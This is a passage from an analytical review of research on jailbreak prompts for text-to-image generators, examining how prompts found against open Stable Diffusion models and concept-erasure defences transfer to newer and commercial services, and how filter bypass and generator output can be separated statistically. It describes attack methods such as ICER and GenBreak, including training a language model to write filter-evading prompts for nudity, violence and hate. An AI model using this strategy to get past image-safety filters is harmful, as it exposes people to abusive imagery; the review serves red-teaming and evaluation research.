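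AdvUnlearn was the hardest target in both studies and for both subjects. It is also the only one of the four models with a changed text encoder; the other three use Stable Diffusion's original CLIP. Prompts may therefore transfer through the shared encoder, but AdvUnlearn is also hard to attack directly, which could also explain the result. To account for this, the next table compares, for nudity, the success rate of a direct search on each target with the average transfer rate from the other three models.

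| Target | Chin and colleagues: direct | Transferred | Liu and colleagues: direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 48.7% | 39.8% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| Safe SD max | 57.4% | 49.6% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Receler | 36.3% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 50.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 17.6% | 17.5% | 30.5% | 10.7% |

In Chin and colleagues' results, AdvUnlearn resisted transferred prompts and direct searches about equally. This was also true for violence, where the direct rate was 23.3% and the average transfer rate was 22.9%. The rates are only roughly comparable, because a direct search could try up to 30 rewrites of each starting prompt.

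Liu and colleagues' results fit the encoder explanation better. Transferred prompts succeeded on AdvUnlearn only about a third as often as prompts written for it. Perhaps the endings their model learned for the original encoder lost their effect on the retrained one. If so, prompts should also transfer poorly in the other direction, but those written for AdvUnlearn did better than any others on the three models with the original encoder. Together, the two studies give the encoder explanation only modest support.

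### Prompts found against harder defences

Liu and colleagues report that their prompts for AdvUnlearn transferred best, and Chin and colleagues report a similar result. Chin's team calls a prompt "universal" if it works on all four models. Of the nudity prompts found against AdvUnlearn, 14.39% were universal, compared with 8.00% to 11.11% of those found against the other models. For violence prompts, the figure was 19.51% for AdvUnlearn and 4.65% to 11.63% for the others. Chin's team concludes that overcoming a stronger defence yields more robust attacks.

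The universal rates are a poor test of this idea. A prompt found against AdvUnlearn already works on the hardest of the four models and only has to work on three easier ones, while a prompt found against ESD still has to work on AdvUnlearn, where most fail. AdvUnlearn could therefore have the highest universal rate even if the prompts found against it were no better than the rest. In Chin and colleagues' tests, those prompts actually had the lowest transfer rate to each of the other three models, for both nudity and violence.

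A fairer comparison uses only prompts that worked on the same two models. For example, some prompts found on AdvUnlearn also worked on ESD, and some found on ESD also worked on AdvUnlearn. To be universal, prompts in either group must also work on the same two remaining models. Dividing each universal rate by the corresponding transfer rate gives the share of each group that was universal.

| Passed AdvUnlearn and | Nudity, found on AdvUnlearn | Nudity, found on the other model | Violence, found on AdvUnlearn | Violence, found on the other model |
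|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 42% | 46% | 48% | 27% |
| Safe SD max | 32% | 37% | 57% | 52% |
| Receler | 58% | 82% | 55% | 20% |

For nudity, the prompts found on AdvUnlearn were less likely to be universal in all three comparisons, but for violence they were more likely to be. This gives the idea some support for violence and none for nudity. The groups are small, since the published percentages imply between 28 and 72 prompts in each.

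Liu and colleagues' result appears stronger, because the prompts found for AdvUnlearn had the highest transfer rate to each of the other models. The published rates imply that there were only 61 of these prompts. On Safe Stable Diffusion max, 77.1% of them transferred, compared with 72.6% of Receler's prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. Their 29-point lead over ESD's prompts on Receler is unlikely to be chance.

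The choice of starting prompts may explain much of that lead. Liu and colleagues used a separate set for each defence, made up of prompts that had failed on it. Because AdvUnlearn blocks so much, its set could include many prompts that would have worked on ESD or Receler without an added ending. Chin and colleagues avoided this by starting only with prompts that had failed on all the defended models, and in their tests the lead disappeared.

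A control in *AutoPrompt* strongly suggests that optimisation helps prompts transfer. Liu and colleagues added the same stock ending to every starting prompt, without any optimisation, and these prompts succeeded 32% of the time on ESD and 30.5% on Receler. Their prompts transferred from AdvUnlearn succeeded 63.9% and 70.5% of the time. However, the control used each target's own set of starting prompts, all of which had already failed on that target. The paper does not report how often AdvUnlearn's starting prompts, unchanged, succeed on the other three models.

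*FLIRT* provides a third test because it covers Safe Stable Diffusion at several strengths. Averaged over the other four versions, the transfer rate was 76% for prompts found on the plain version, 71% for weak, 81% for medium, 88% for strong and 77% for max. The rise from weak to strong fits the idea that searching against a stronger defence finds prompts that transfer better, but the rate drops at max, and the medium and strong versions also had the most repeated prompts. Filtering prompts through a strong defence is a useful way to get a short list that works widely, but these three studies don't establish that searching against one produces better prompts.

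### From older models to newer ones

Tests between versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 cannot separate the possible causes of transfer because the versions have too much in common. The newer models tested have different generators, larger or additional encoders, and partly different training data.

Chin and colleagues took 128 universal nudity prompts found on defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three newer models without concept erasure. All 128 worked on FLUX.1, 86.7% worked on Stable Diffusion XL and 79.7% worked on Stable Diffusion 3. Searching for prompts directly on FLUX.1 and XL with ICER did no better, succeeding with 96% and 84% of a subset of 100 starting prompts.

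The new models had none of the four defences that the prompts had already passed, which could have raised these rates. The prompts may simply describe nudity clearly enough for any unguarded generator to draw it. Chin and colleagues give no rate for the unmodified prompts on the newer models, so the search's contribution is unknown. FLUX.1 may also have used words that never reached the source model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 cuts a prompt off after 77 tokens, and ICER's prompts are often longer, while the T5 encoder in FLUX.1 can process more.

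The same experiment tested prompts from six other methods, which gives some idea of how much the selection mattered. The table shows the share of prompts that produced nudity on each new model.

| Method | Prompts | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICER | 128 | 100% | 79.7% | 86.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 61 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| P4D | 272 | 87.9% | 87.1% | 94.5% |
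| PEZ | 150 | 64.7% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 159 | 61.0% | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 150 | 60.0% | 55.3% | 58.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 188 | 52.7% | 46.3% | 54.3% |

P4D's 272 prompts can't all have been universal, because P4D had succeeded on AdvUnlearn with only about 3% of 466 starting prompts. Yet they did better than ICER's on both Stable Diffusion 3 and XL, so a prompt evidently doesn't need to pass four defences to work on an unguarded model. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion all use gradient optimisation, but more than half of their prompts still worked on each of the three newer models. The rates can't show how much of this came from the optimised tokens, because P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk can keep the original prompt's words and insert tokens among them.

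In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept average success rates above 50% on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, although rates for sexual content alone were 43% to 51%.

### Harmless prompts transfer too

If transfer comes from a flaw in safety measures, prompts optimised for some harmless purpose need not transfer. An experiment in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) helps to check this. They used a method called PAG to train a language model to rewrite short prompts so that Stable Diffusion 1.4 would draw more attractive pictures. The score is the gain in predicted aesthetic quality over the original prompt, with a penalty if the picture departs from that prompt. Most tests of unsafe prompts lack such a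 baseline.

PAG's prompts scored 0.88 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yun and colleagues then tested prompts developed for that model on four others, without further training. The table includes results for the language model before PAG training, when it had learned only from examples of prompts improved by people. It also includes results for a rule that adds the same stock phrases to every prompt.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SSD-1B | SDXL-Turbo | Stable Diffusion 3 |
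|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Before PAG training | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Stock phrases | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The improvement carried over to every model. It was smaller on SSD-1B and SDXL-Turbo, which are faster models derived from Stable Diffusion XL, but on Stable Diffusion 3 it was at least as large as on the source model. So harmless prompts transfer too. Generators respond similarly to much of the same wording, and a search can presumably exploit this to produce forbidden pictures as well as attractive ones.

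The stock phrases achieved between 80% and 98% of PAG's score, depending on the model, so most of the gain that transferred didn't require fitting each prompt to the source model. Unsafe prompts might behave the same way, with plain descriptions of a subject accounting for most of the transfer and the search adding a little. The comparison can't show how much the search would add, because PAG's score is an average gain in quality, while a transfer rate counts successes and failures.

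Optimisation can also fit prompts too closely to the model they were optimised on. Yun and colleagues trained Promptist, an earlier method, for the same score. It scored slightly higher than the starting model, which had no reward training, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.80 to 0.78) but slightly lower on the other three image models. These differences are about as large as the reported variation between runs. Yun and colleagues observed that Promptist adds much the same endings to every prompt, and they attribute PAG's better transfer to its greater variety.

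Two other studies of harmless prompts extend the result to newer models. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes a search for prompts that make FLUX.2 klein reproduce a given picture. These prompts also outperformed ordinary machine-written descriptions on two older models, SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. In *ConceptMix++* (2025), prompts optimised for Stable Diffusion 3.5 achieved about 85% as much gain on DALL·E 3 as prompts optimised for DALL·E 3 itself. Prompts optimised for DALL·E 3 transferred less well to other models. Since the prompts were harmless, differences in safeguard strength are unlikely to explain this asymmetry.

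## The same fixed prompts run on many models

A transfer test starts with prompts that a search kept because they worked on one model, so its result depends partly on the search. Researchers can instead fix a set of prompts in advance and run all of them on every model. If the prompts were not tuned to a source model, the results show how often the same prompt works on several models without any search. The results also include prompts that do not work on a given model, which a search usually discards, and they can provide a baseline for judging transfer rates.

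The best-known sets are not completely neutral, however, because their makers collected many of the prompts from users of Stable Diffusion.

### Eleven open models on one prompt set

Schramowski and colleagues published the I2P (inappropriate image prompts) set alongside Safe Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, for 26 words and phrases describing hate, violence, sexual content and four other subjects. They collected the prompts of up to 250 closely matching images for each search term, then removed duplicates, leaving 4,703 prompts. Perspective rated only 1.5% of these as toxic.

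They then generated ten new images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the detectors Q16 and NudeNet flagged 39% of the images. They put the detectors' false-alarm rate at roughly 9%. If the detectors missed nothing, the true share of unsafe images would be about 33%.

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, ran the same prompts on eleven open models, again with ten images per prompt and the same two detectors. All eleven models were trained on all or part of LAION-5B, a collection of web images, some through the Stable Diffusion version they build on. The table gives the share of images flagged.

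| Model | Text encoder | All prompts | Sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 38% | 29% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 38% | 29% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | OpenCLIP | 36% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 35% | 22% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal (tuned from 1.5) | CLIP | 33% | 26% |
| Epic Diffusion (blend of 1.x models) | CLIP | 36% | 28% |
| A version tuned for sexualized images | CLIP | 51% | 44% |
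| AltDiffusion (built on 1.4) | Multilingual CLIP | 34% | 27% |
| MultiFusion (built on 1.4) | Based on a language model | 31% | 22% |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5, as in Imagen | 38% | 22% |
| Paella | Not listed | 55% | 41% |

Nine of the eleven rates lie between 31% and 38%, but this similarity is less impressive because all the models except DeepFloyd IF and Paella are versions of Stable Diffusion or built on it. DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different encoder and generates images differently, had the same rate as Stable Diffusion 1.4, 38%. Paella reached 55%, which surprised Brack and colleagues because it was trained on similar data. They note that the detectors weren't designed for generated images and may respond to style or quality, which could explain some of the difference.

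MultiFusion uses the same generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a much more capable encoder, and its rate was seven points lower. Most of the failures therefore remained with the new encoder, though not necessarily on the same prompts. Filtering the training data also had a modest effect. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 strictly removed pornographic images, and its rate on sexual prompts was six points lower than version 1.4's. But two nearly identical experiments on version 1.4 also differed by six points, with Schramowski and colleagues measuring 35% on sexual prompts and Brack and colleagues 29%.

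All of these models had few safeguards against unsafe prompts. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) likewise gave harmful prompts to ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals or other safety measures in any of them. If two models without safeguards produce unsafe images at similar rates, that may only mean that both can follow a prompt.

Brack and colleagues also estimated the share of images that the detectors would flag for the worst prompt in a random draw of 25. It averaged 97% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and more than 90% on every other model. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a written instruction to avoid harmful subjects, the overall rate fell from 38% to 12%, but the worst of 25 prompts still averaged 69%. Each model therefore has some prompts whose images are almost always flagged. If these prompts were the same on all eleven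 models, that would be strong evidence of a common cause, but the published averages don't show which prompts they are.

### Four models and a set of harmless captions

*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared four open models that have less in common. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, while Latent Diffusion, a close relative, uses BERT, an encoder trained only on text. DALL·E 2-demo, an independent reimplementation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, also uses CLIP. These three were trained on different parts of LAION. DALL·E mini has a different design altogether and was trained on three other collections of captioned images.

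The team assembled three sets of harmful prompts: 500 toxic sentences from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica, and 30 that they built by inserting phrases about harmful subjects into a template. As a baseline, they added 500 everyday captions from MSCOCO. Each model generated three images per prompt. The team labelled 800 of these images by hand, trained a classifier on 60% of them and used it to classify the results. On the remaining 40%, held back for testing, it had 87% precision and 78% recall. The table shows the share of images the classifier flagged.

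| Prompts | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2-demo | DALL·E mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 18.1% | 22.0% | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| Lexica | 39.3% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 33.3% |
| Template | 68.9% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Everyday captions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The study's main figure for Stable Diffusion, 18.92%, includes the everyday captions, which account for about a third of the images. Without them, the rates are about 29% for Stable Diffusion, 25% for DALL·E mini, 23% for Latent Diffusion and 11% for DALL·E 2-demo. DALL·E mini came close to Stable Diffusion even though its developers hadn't used LAION, so models trained on different collections can have similar failure rates.

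Although the two models produced similar totals of unsafe images, the mix of types differed. Over all the prompts, 4.65% of Stable Diffusion's images were sexually explicit, compared with 0.63% of DALL·E mini's. DALL·E mini produced more disturbing images (8.06% vs. 5.62%) and more hateful ones (2.72% vs. 1.79%). Many of the prompts that gave sexual images on Stable Diffusion must have given something else on DALL·E mini.

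The choice of prompts may have raised Stable Diffusion's rate of unsafe images. The Lexica prompts came from its users, and Qu and colleagues kept the 500 of 2,470 sentences from 4chan that Stable Diffusion's images matched best. Even so, Latent Diffusion had the highest rate on the 4chan prompts.

To explain the differences in risk, Qu and colleagues used a separate captioning model to measure how well each model's images matched the harmful prompts. DALL·E 2-demo had the lowest score, 0.31, and was also the safest. The other three scored between 0.37 and 0.40. This pattern is what one would expect if plain descriptions cause most of the failures, but the evidence is weak because there were only four models and some prompts were selected by the same measure.

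### Harmless-looking prompts from volunteers

Adversarial Nibbler, the crowdsourced Google project whose prompts *ART* used for comparison, asked the public to find implicit prompts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and received up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without labels. If they saw a harmful image, they could submit it with the prompt and answer questions about it. The project collected 1,518 such pairs from 88 people, one of whom contributed more than a third.

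Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240. They could revise a prompt until something harmful appeared, so they were doing by hand what automated search does, with the five models as a joint source. Each prompt also produced twelve images, so a harmful one could easily appear by chance. A submission shows only that one of the five models failed once, not that all five share a weakness.

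Five professional raters checked each prompt-image pair. A prompt or image counted as safe only if at least three raters judged it safe. By this rule, about 31% of the pairs combined a safe prompt with an unsafe image. In many of the others, the raters judged the prompt itself unsafe despite its innocent wording.

Every prompt went to several models at once, so the project was well suited to measuring how often the same prompt makes more than one model fail. Quaye and colleagues chose not to report results by model because they wanted to find new kinds of harm, they didn't want to publicize the weaknesses of particular models, and the services could change during the competition. They advise against using the data to rank models.

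The prompts are more useful for testing later models, since no participant could have adjusted a prompt to those models. *ART* tested the prompts on one such model, FLUX.1-dev.

### False claims on commercial generators

Newer prompt sets cover more subjects. *T2ISafety* (2025) adds fairness and privacy to the usual list of harms. *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the approach to misinformation and to current commercial services. Its benchmark contains 1,000 statements that human reviewers confirmed to be false, on ten subjects such as elections, health and the economy. Fixed templates turn each statement into ten prompts, one for each of ten formats that people tend to trust, including newspaper pages, official documents and phone alerts, for a total of 10,000 prompts. Because the templates are fixed, the basic test involves no search.

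GPT-5.4 scored each image from 1 to 5 for how clearly and convincingly it presented the false claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows the success rates for five of the formats and for all ten together.

| Format | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Grok Imagen 2.0 | Seedream 5.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 93.9% | 68.4% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Newspaper page | 92.3% | 32.5% | 94.0% | 63.6% |
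| Public notice | 84.6% | 88.8% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Chat record | 64.6% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 61.6% |
| Documentary photo | 23.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% | 23.0% |
| All ten formats | 77.0% | 55.8% | 89.4% | 73.2% |

Four companies' products all failed often on unoptimised prompts. Ye and colleagues also ran a search that raised each generator's overall rate above 96%, but it rewrote the prompts separately for each generator, so those figures don't measure transfer.

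Documentary photographs had the lowest rate on all four generators. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safeguards for that format. A simpler explanation is that a photograph has little room for text and can rarely state a whole claim, so the generators may share a difficulty with the task rather than a safeguard. GPT-Image-2's documentary images scored 3.99 on average, which suggests that many conveyed part of the claim.

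Similar success rates can also have different causes. The rates for GPT-Image-2 and Seedream were within four points of each other, but when Ye and colleagues asked the generators to assess the claims, GPT-Image-2 identified all of them as misinformation and Seedream only 45.9%. GPT-Image-2 evidently drew claims that it could identify as false, whereas Seedream may often have drawn claims that it would have classified as true.

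Ye and colleagues don't report how often the same prompt succeeded on two or more generators. If GPT-Image-2 and Seedream both ran all 10,000 prompts, at least 50% of the prompts must have succeeded on both, because the two success rates, 77.0% and 73.2%, add up to 150.2%. If the two generators failed independently, about 56% would have succeeded on both. But the generators may not have run the same prompts. The published rates for Nano Banana 2 correspond to 446 successes in 799 images, or about 80 images per format, while those for Grok Imagen fit about 300 images per format.

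### Equal averages, different prompts

On documentary photographs, GPT-Image-2 and Seedream had almost the same success rates, 23.9% and 23.0%. Suppose both ran the same 1,000 prompts, so 239 succeeded on GPT-Image-2 and 230 on Seedream. The next table shows four of the many ways those successes could overlap.

| | Greatest overlap | Partial overlap | Chance overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
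| Succeeded on both | 230 | 140 | 55 | 0 |
| Only on GPT-Image-2 | 9 | 99 | 184 | 239 |
| Only on Seedream | 0 | 90 | 175 | 230 |
| On neither | 761 | 671 | 586 | 531 |
| Same result on both | 99.1% | 81.1% | 64.1% | 53.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Transfer rate to Seedream | 96% | 59% | 23% | 0% |

The averages are identical in every column, but the transfer rate ranges from 0% to 96%. Simple agreement is misleading too. With chance overlap, the generators give the same result on 64.1% of prompts, mainly because most prompts fail on both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

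κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance from the two success rates. Here E = 0.239 × 0.230 + 0.761 × 0.770, or 0.641. Qu and colleagues used a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, to check whether their human labellers agreed about images. Researchers could use it in the same way for several generators, treating each as a labeller that marks every prompt as a success or a failure.

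Some formats are easier than others for every generator, and this alone raises kappa above zero. If GPT-Image-2 and Seedream succeeded independently within each of the ten formats, their published rates would give a kappa of about 0.19 over the whole benchmark. Calculating kappa separately for each format removes this effect. A judge that wrongly flags certain subjects on both generators will also make them appear to agree.

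Random variation in a generator's output lowers the measured agreement between models. If every prompt had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, even two runs of the same generator would have an expected kappa of zero. Researchers therefore need to run each generator twice and compare its agreement with itself to its agreement with others. If they have several images per prompt, they can also correlate each prompt's share of harmful images between models, which keeps more information than a single yes or no.

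Few public datasets allow this calculation. I2P gives the percentage of flagged images for each prompt, but only for Stable Diffusion. *Unsafe Diffusion* reports rates by model, prompt set and type of harm. Adversarial Nibbler has released labels for individual prompt-image pairs, and a sample of 1,000 pairs on Hugging Face includes each rater's answers, but these measure agreement among raters rather than models. Google's repository for the 
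dataset holds back some of the data as a test set, which is available on request. For *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye and colleagues generated candidates with all four services but kept only the best image for each prompt, so their collection doesn't show which other services also failed.

Brack and colleagues probably have the most promising data. They generated about 47,000 images with each of eleven models from the same 4,703 prompts, and the flags for each prompt would be enough to calculate agreement between every pair of models.

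## Reported transfer to commercial services

A search run directly on a commercial service gets little feedback, because the service usually returns an error instead of a picture when a filter blocks a request, and the error doesn't show how close the prompt came to passing. This is another reason to search on an open model first and then try the results on the paid service. *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chin, Fritz and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the ICER paper, recommends this as a cheap way to test commercial systems.

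The main evidence comes from four methods published in 2024 and 2025. The ART and AutoPrompt papers show only examples. The ICER paper gives success rates, and *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports how often each service returned any image.

| Method | Prompts found on | Tried on | Number of prompts | Attempts per prompt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Stable Diffusion | DALL·E 3, Midjourney | "Several" on DALL·E 3; not given for Midjourney | Not given | Not given |
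| AutoPrompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Midjourney, Leonardo | Examples only | Not given | Not given |
| ICER | Defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 3, Midjourney | 104 or 128 | Three in the tests on open models | NudeNet in the tests on open models |
| GenBreak | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 Medium, with filters | Leonardo, fal.ai, Stability AI | 100 per subject | One | Average of two or three detectors |

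All four appear to have reused existing prompts instead of rerunning the search on the service, although this is unclear for ART on Midjourney.

### Examples without a count

*ART* presents its evidence on commercial services in two short appendices. Li and colleagues write that they tried "several safe prompts generated by ART" on DALL·E 3, and show harmful pictures that resulted. The wording suggests that they reused prompts from their Stable Diffusion experiments. The Midjourney appendix presents only the pictures, so the prompts may have come from a search run on Midjourney itself.

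Li and colleagues found the pictures from DALL·E 3 less extreme than those from Stable Diffusion, though some showed nudity, blood or violent and illegal acts. Midjourney was stricter about sexual content but still produced violent and illegal scenes. Li and colleagues don't report how many prompts failed on either service.

Even a very low success rate can produce a few successes. The untrained writer in *RISE* had a 6.19% success rate on DALL·E 3. At that rate, 100 prompts would give about six successes, enough for a small gallery of examples, without any search on an open model.

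Liu and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tried the resulting prompts on Midjourney and Leonardo. They show successful examples from both services and conclude that the prompts "generalize effectively", but they did not count how often the prompts worked there. In their tests on open models, where they did count, transfer rates ranged from 9.8% to 77.1%, depending on the pair of models. A few successful examples could come from either end of that range.

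*On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) contains two examples of a different kind of transfer to DALL·E 3. The prompts have short endings, found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, that make a generator draw a chosen object instead of the one requested. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which makes this kind of transfer harder. The two examples don't show whether the rewritten prompts kept the endings themselves or only their meaning.

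### ICER on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney

Chin and colleagues tested ICER's universal prompts, those that had already worked on all four defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these prompts, 35.58% succeeded on DALL·E 3 and 41.35% succeeded on Midjourney.

It is unclear how many prompts were tested on the commercial services. The results table gives 128, and the rates for open models fit that number (79.7% is 102 out of 128, for example). The commercial rates of 35.58% and 41.35% don't match any whole number out of 128, but they do match 37 and 43 out of 104. A smaller set of prompts seems more likely than refusals, because both services would have had to refuse exactly 24 of the 128. If they did, the rate for DALL·E 3 over all 128 would be 28.9%.

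The number of attempts could make a bigger difference. On open models, Chin and colleagues generated three images per prompt and counted a success if NudeNet flagged any of them. If they used the same rule on DALL·E 3, the share of images flagged could range from 12%, if each successful prompt worked once in three tries, to 36%, if each worked every time.

NudeNet may also have missed some nudity and flagged some images that contained none. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that it missed 92% of the nudity violations on DALL·E 3. But Chin and colleagues also used a NudeNet classifier that scores the whole picture. They raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 because the lower setting gave many false alarms, though some may have remained.

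Only 8% to 14% of the nudity prompts that ICER found against each defence were universal. If 36% of the universal prompts work on DALL·E 3, then at least 3% to 5% of all the nudity prompts found against that defence do, and more if some of the other prompts also work.

The universal prompts succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on open models without defences, but most of them failed on the two commercial services. The difference is evidently due to something in those services, which could be a filter, a rewriting step or a generator that is less likely to draw nudity. A success rate alone can't distinguish between these causes, but a bypass rate for the same prompts helps narrow them down.

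### GenBreak's single-attempt test

Wang and colleagues trained a language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, to write prompts for pictures of nudity, violence or hate. They first trained it on examples written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or taken from an earlier automated attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then trained it on an open image generator protected by two text classifiers and the image filter distributed with Stable Diffusion. The training rewarded harmful pictures, variety and prompts that got past the filters. They trained a separate language model for each subject and each source model, Stable Diffusion 2.1 or Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

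With Stable Diffusion 2.1, 60.8% of the nudity prompts got through the active filters and produced a harmful image, as did 89.7% of the violence prompts and 84.6% of the hate prompts.

For the commercial test, Wang and colleagues randomly chose 100 prompts for each subject and sent each prompt once to each service. They did the same with prompts from ART and Curiosity. Curiosity also trains a prompt writer, but rewards it for harm and variety, not for getting past filters. The test at Stability AI covered only nudity because the service did not check for violence or hate at the time.

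The judge averaged the scores of several detectors and counted a picture as harmful if the average was above 0.5. For nudity, the detectors were NudeNet, LLaVA Guard and the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*. For violence and hate, Wang and colleagues left out NudeNet, which made LLaVA Guard's score decisive. LLaVA Guard gives only 0 or 1, so the average of the two scores can exceed 0.5 only if it gives 1, and then any score above zero from the other detector is enough.

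The detectors' scores were also part of the training reward, so the writer may have learned to produce pictures that the detectors rate as more harmful than they are. Averaging several detectors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In each cell of the table, the first number is how many of the 100 prompts returned an image, and the second is how many returned a harmful one.

| Service and subject | GenBreak | Curiosity | ART |
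|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, nudity | 80 / 70 | 2 / 0 | 89 / 6 |
| fal.ai, nudity | 42 / 30 | 55 / 22 | 97 / 3 |
| Stability AI, nudity | 95 / 47 | 60 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Leonardo, violence | 83 / 67 | 64 / 55 | 79 / 6 |
| fal.ai, violence | 100 / 80 | 99 / 74 | 95 / 8 |
| Leonardo, hate | 96 / 65 | 61 / 38 | 85 / 1 |
| fal.ai, hate | 100 / 75 | 100 / 90 | 99 / 3 |

GenBreak's success rates are high for a single attempt, and Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need only a few attempts to get a harmful picture. This is reasonable if the attacker uses a different prompt each time, because even at fal.ai's 30% rate, three prompts drawn at random would have about a 66% chance of including one that works. Repeating a single prompt might not help, since some prompts may never work.

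With 100 prompts, each of the three nudity rates has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points. The real margin is probably somewhat larger, because GenBreak's nudity prompts resembled one another more than Curiosity's or ART's did, and similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

These figures are attack success rates, not transfer rates, because the random draw included prompts that had failed on the source model. Suppose the nudity prompts came from the writer trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where about 61 in 100 worked. At least 31 of those 61 must be among the 70 that worked on Leonardo, so the transfer rate would be between 51% and 100%. The same reasoning gives 13% to 77% for Stability AI and 0% to 49% for fal.ai.

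ART's prompts nearly always returned an image but rarely a harmful one. This doesn't show that they failed to transfer, because by the same judge they had rarely succeeded on filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1 either (0% to 4.6% of the time). Li and colleagues had reported a 57.87% success rate for ART on the same model, but they used no filters around the generator and a more lenient rule for counting successes, which probably explains much of the gap. ART's pictures on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney may also be rare successes among many harmless results.

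### Separating the filter from the generator

An attack on a commercial service has to get an image back, and the image has to be harmful. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

attack success rate = bypass rate × share of returned images that are harmful.

Dividing GenBreak's success rates for nudity by its bypass rates gives the last term. The final column of the table shows how often the generator could have produced a harmful image without a filter.

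| Service | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Harmful among returned images | Possible rate without blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 80% | 70% | 88% | 70–90% |
| fal.ai | 42% | 30% | 71% | 30–88% |
| Stability AI | 95% | 47% | 49% | 47–52% |

The last column is necessary because a working filter removes harmful images more often than harmless ones, so the share of harmful images among those returned is lower than the generator's own rate. The generator's rate lies between the attack success rate, if none of the blocked prompts would have produced a harmful image, and the attack success rate plus the share of prompts blocked, if all of them would have.

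fal.ai blocked 58 of the 100 prompts. Its generator might have produced 88 harmful images, of which the filter caught 58 and missed 30. Or it might have produced about 71, with the filter blocking harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. The published figures fit both cases, so they don't show whether the filter blocks harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Either way, blocking kept the success rate on fal.ai well below Leonardo's, since most of the images fal.ai returned were still harmful.

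Leonardo's filter stopped few of GenBreak's prompts, and the generator drew what the others described. But the filter blocked 98 of Curiosity's 100 nudity prompts, which use much more explicit language. This suggests that it relied mainly on the text, and Wang and colleagues name Leonardo as an example of a service that checks prompts.

By contrast, fal.ai blocked 58 of GenBreak's nudity prompts and only 45 of Curiosity's, although Curiosity's were more explicit. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a filter that relied on explicit words should have blocked far more of Curiosity's prompts than GenBreak's. Presumably fal.ai was checking the generated images, in which case the wording of the prompts would matter less.

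Fewer than half of GenBreak's prompts produced a harmful image on Stability AI's service, which blocked only five of them. Even if all five had succeeded, the rate would have been 52%, well below Leonardo's 70%, so blocking alone can't explain the gap. The generator itself may be less likely to produce nudity, or the service might change prompts or soften images without telling the user.

Stability AI blocked 40 of Curiosity's explicit prompts and returned 60 images for the rest, none of which the judge counted as harmful. Even if all 40 blocked prompts would have produced harmful images, the generator would have produced such images less often for Curiosity's explicit prompts than for GenBreak's indirect ones. This would be unlikely if the generator simply followed instructions, so Stability AI probably had some safeguard that acted on the wording without blocking the request.

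fal.ai returned all of GenBreak's images for violence and hate, and GenBreak's success rates were 80% and 75% respectively. Because no filter blocked any images, these rates reflect only how often the judge rated the generator's output unsafe. Curiosity scored 74% on violence, a difference that could be due to chance, and 90% on hate, which was clearly better than GenBreak. With no filter to get past, disguising the request had no benefit and may have made the images milder. The test didn't include plain requests, but they might have done about as well.

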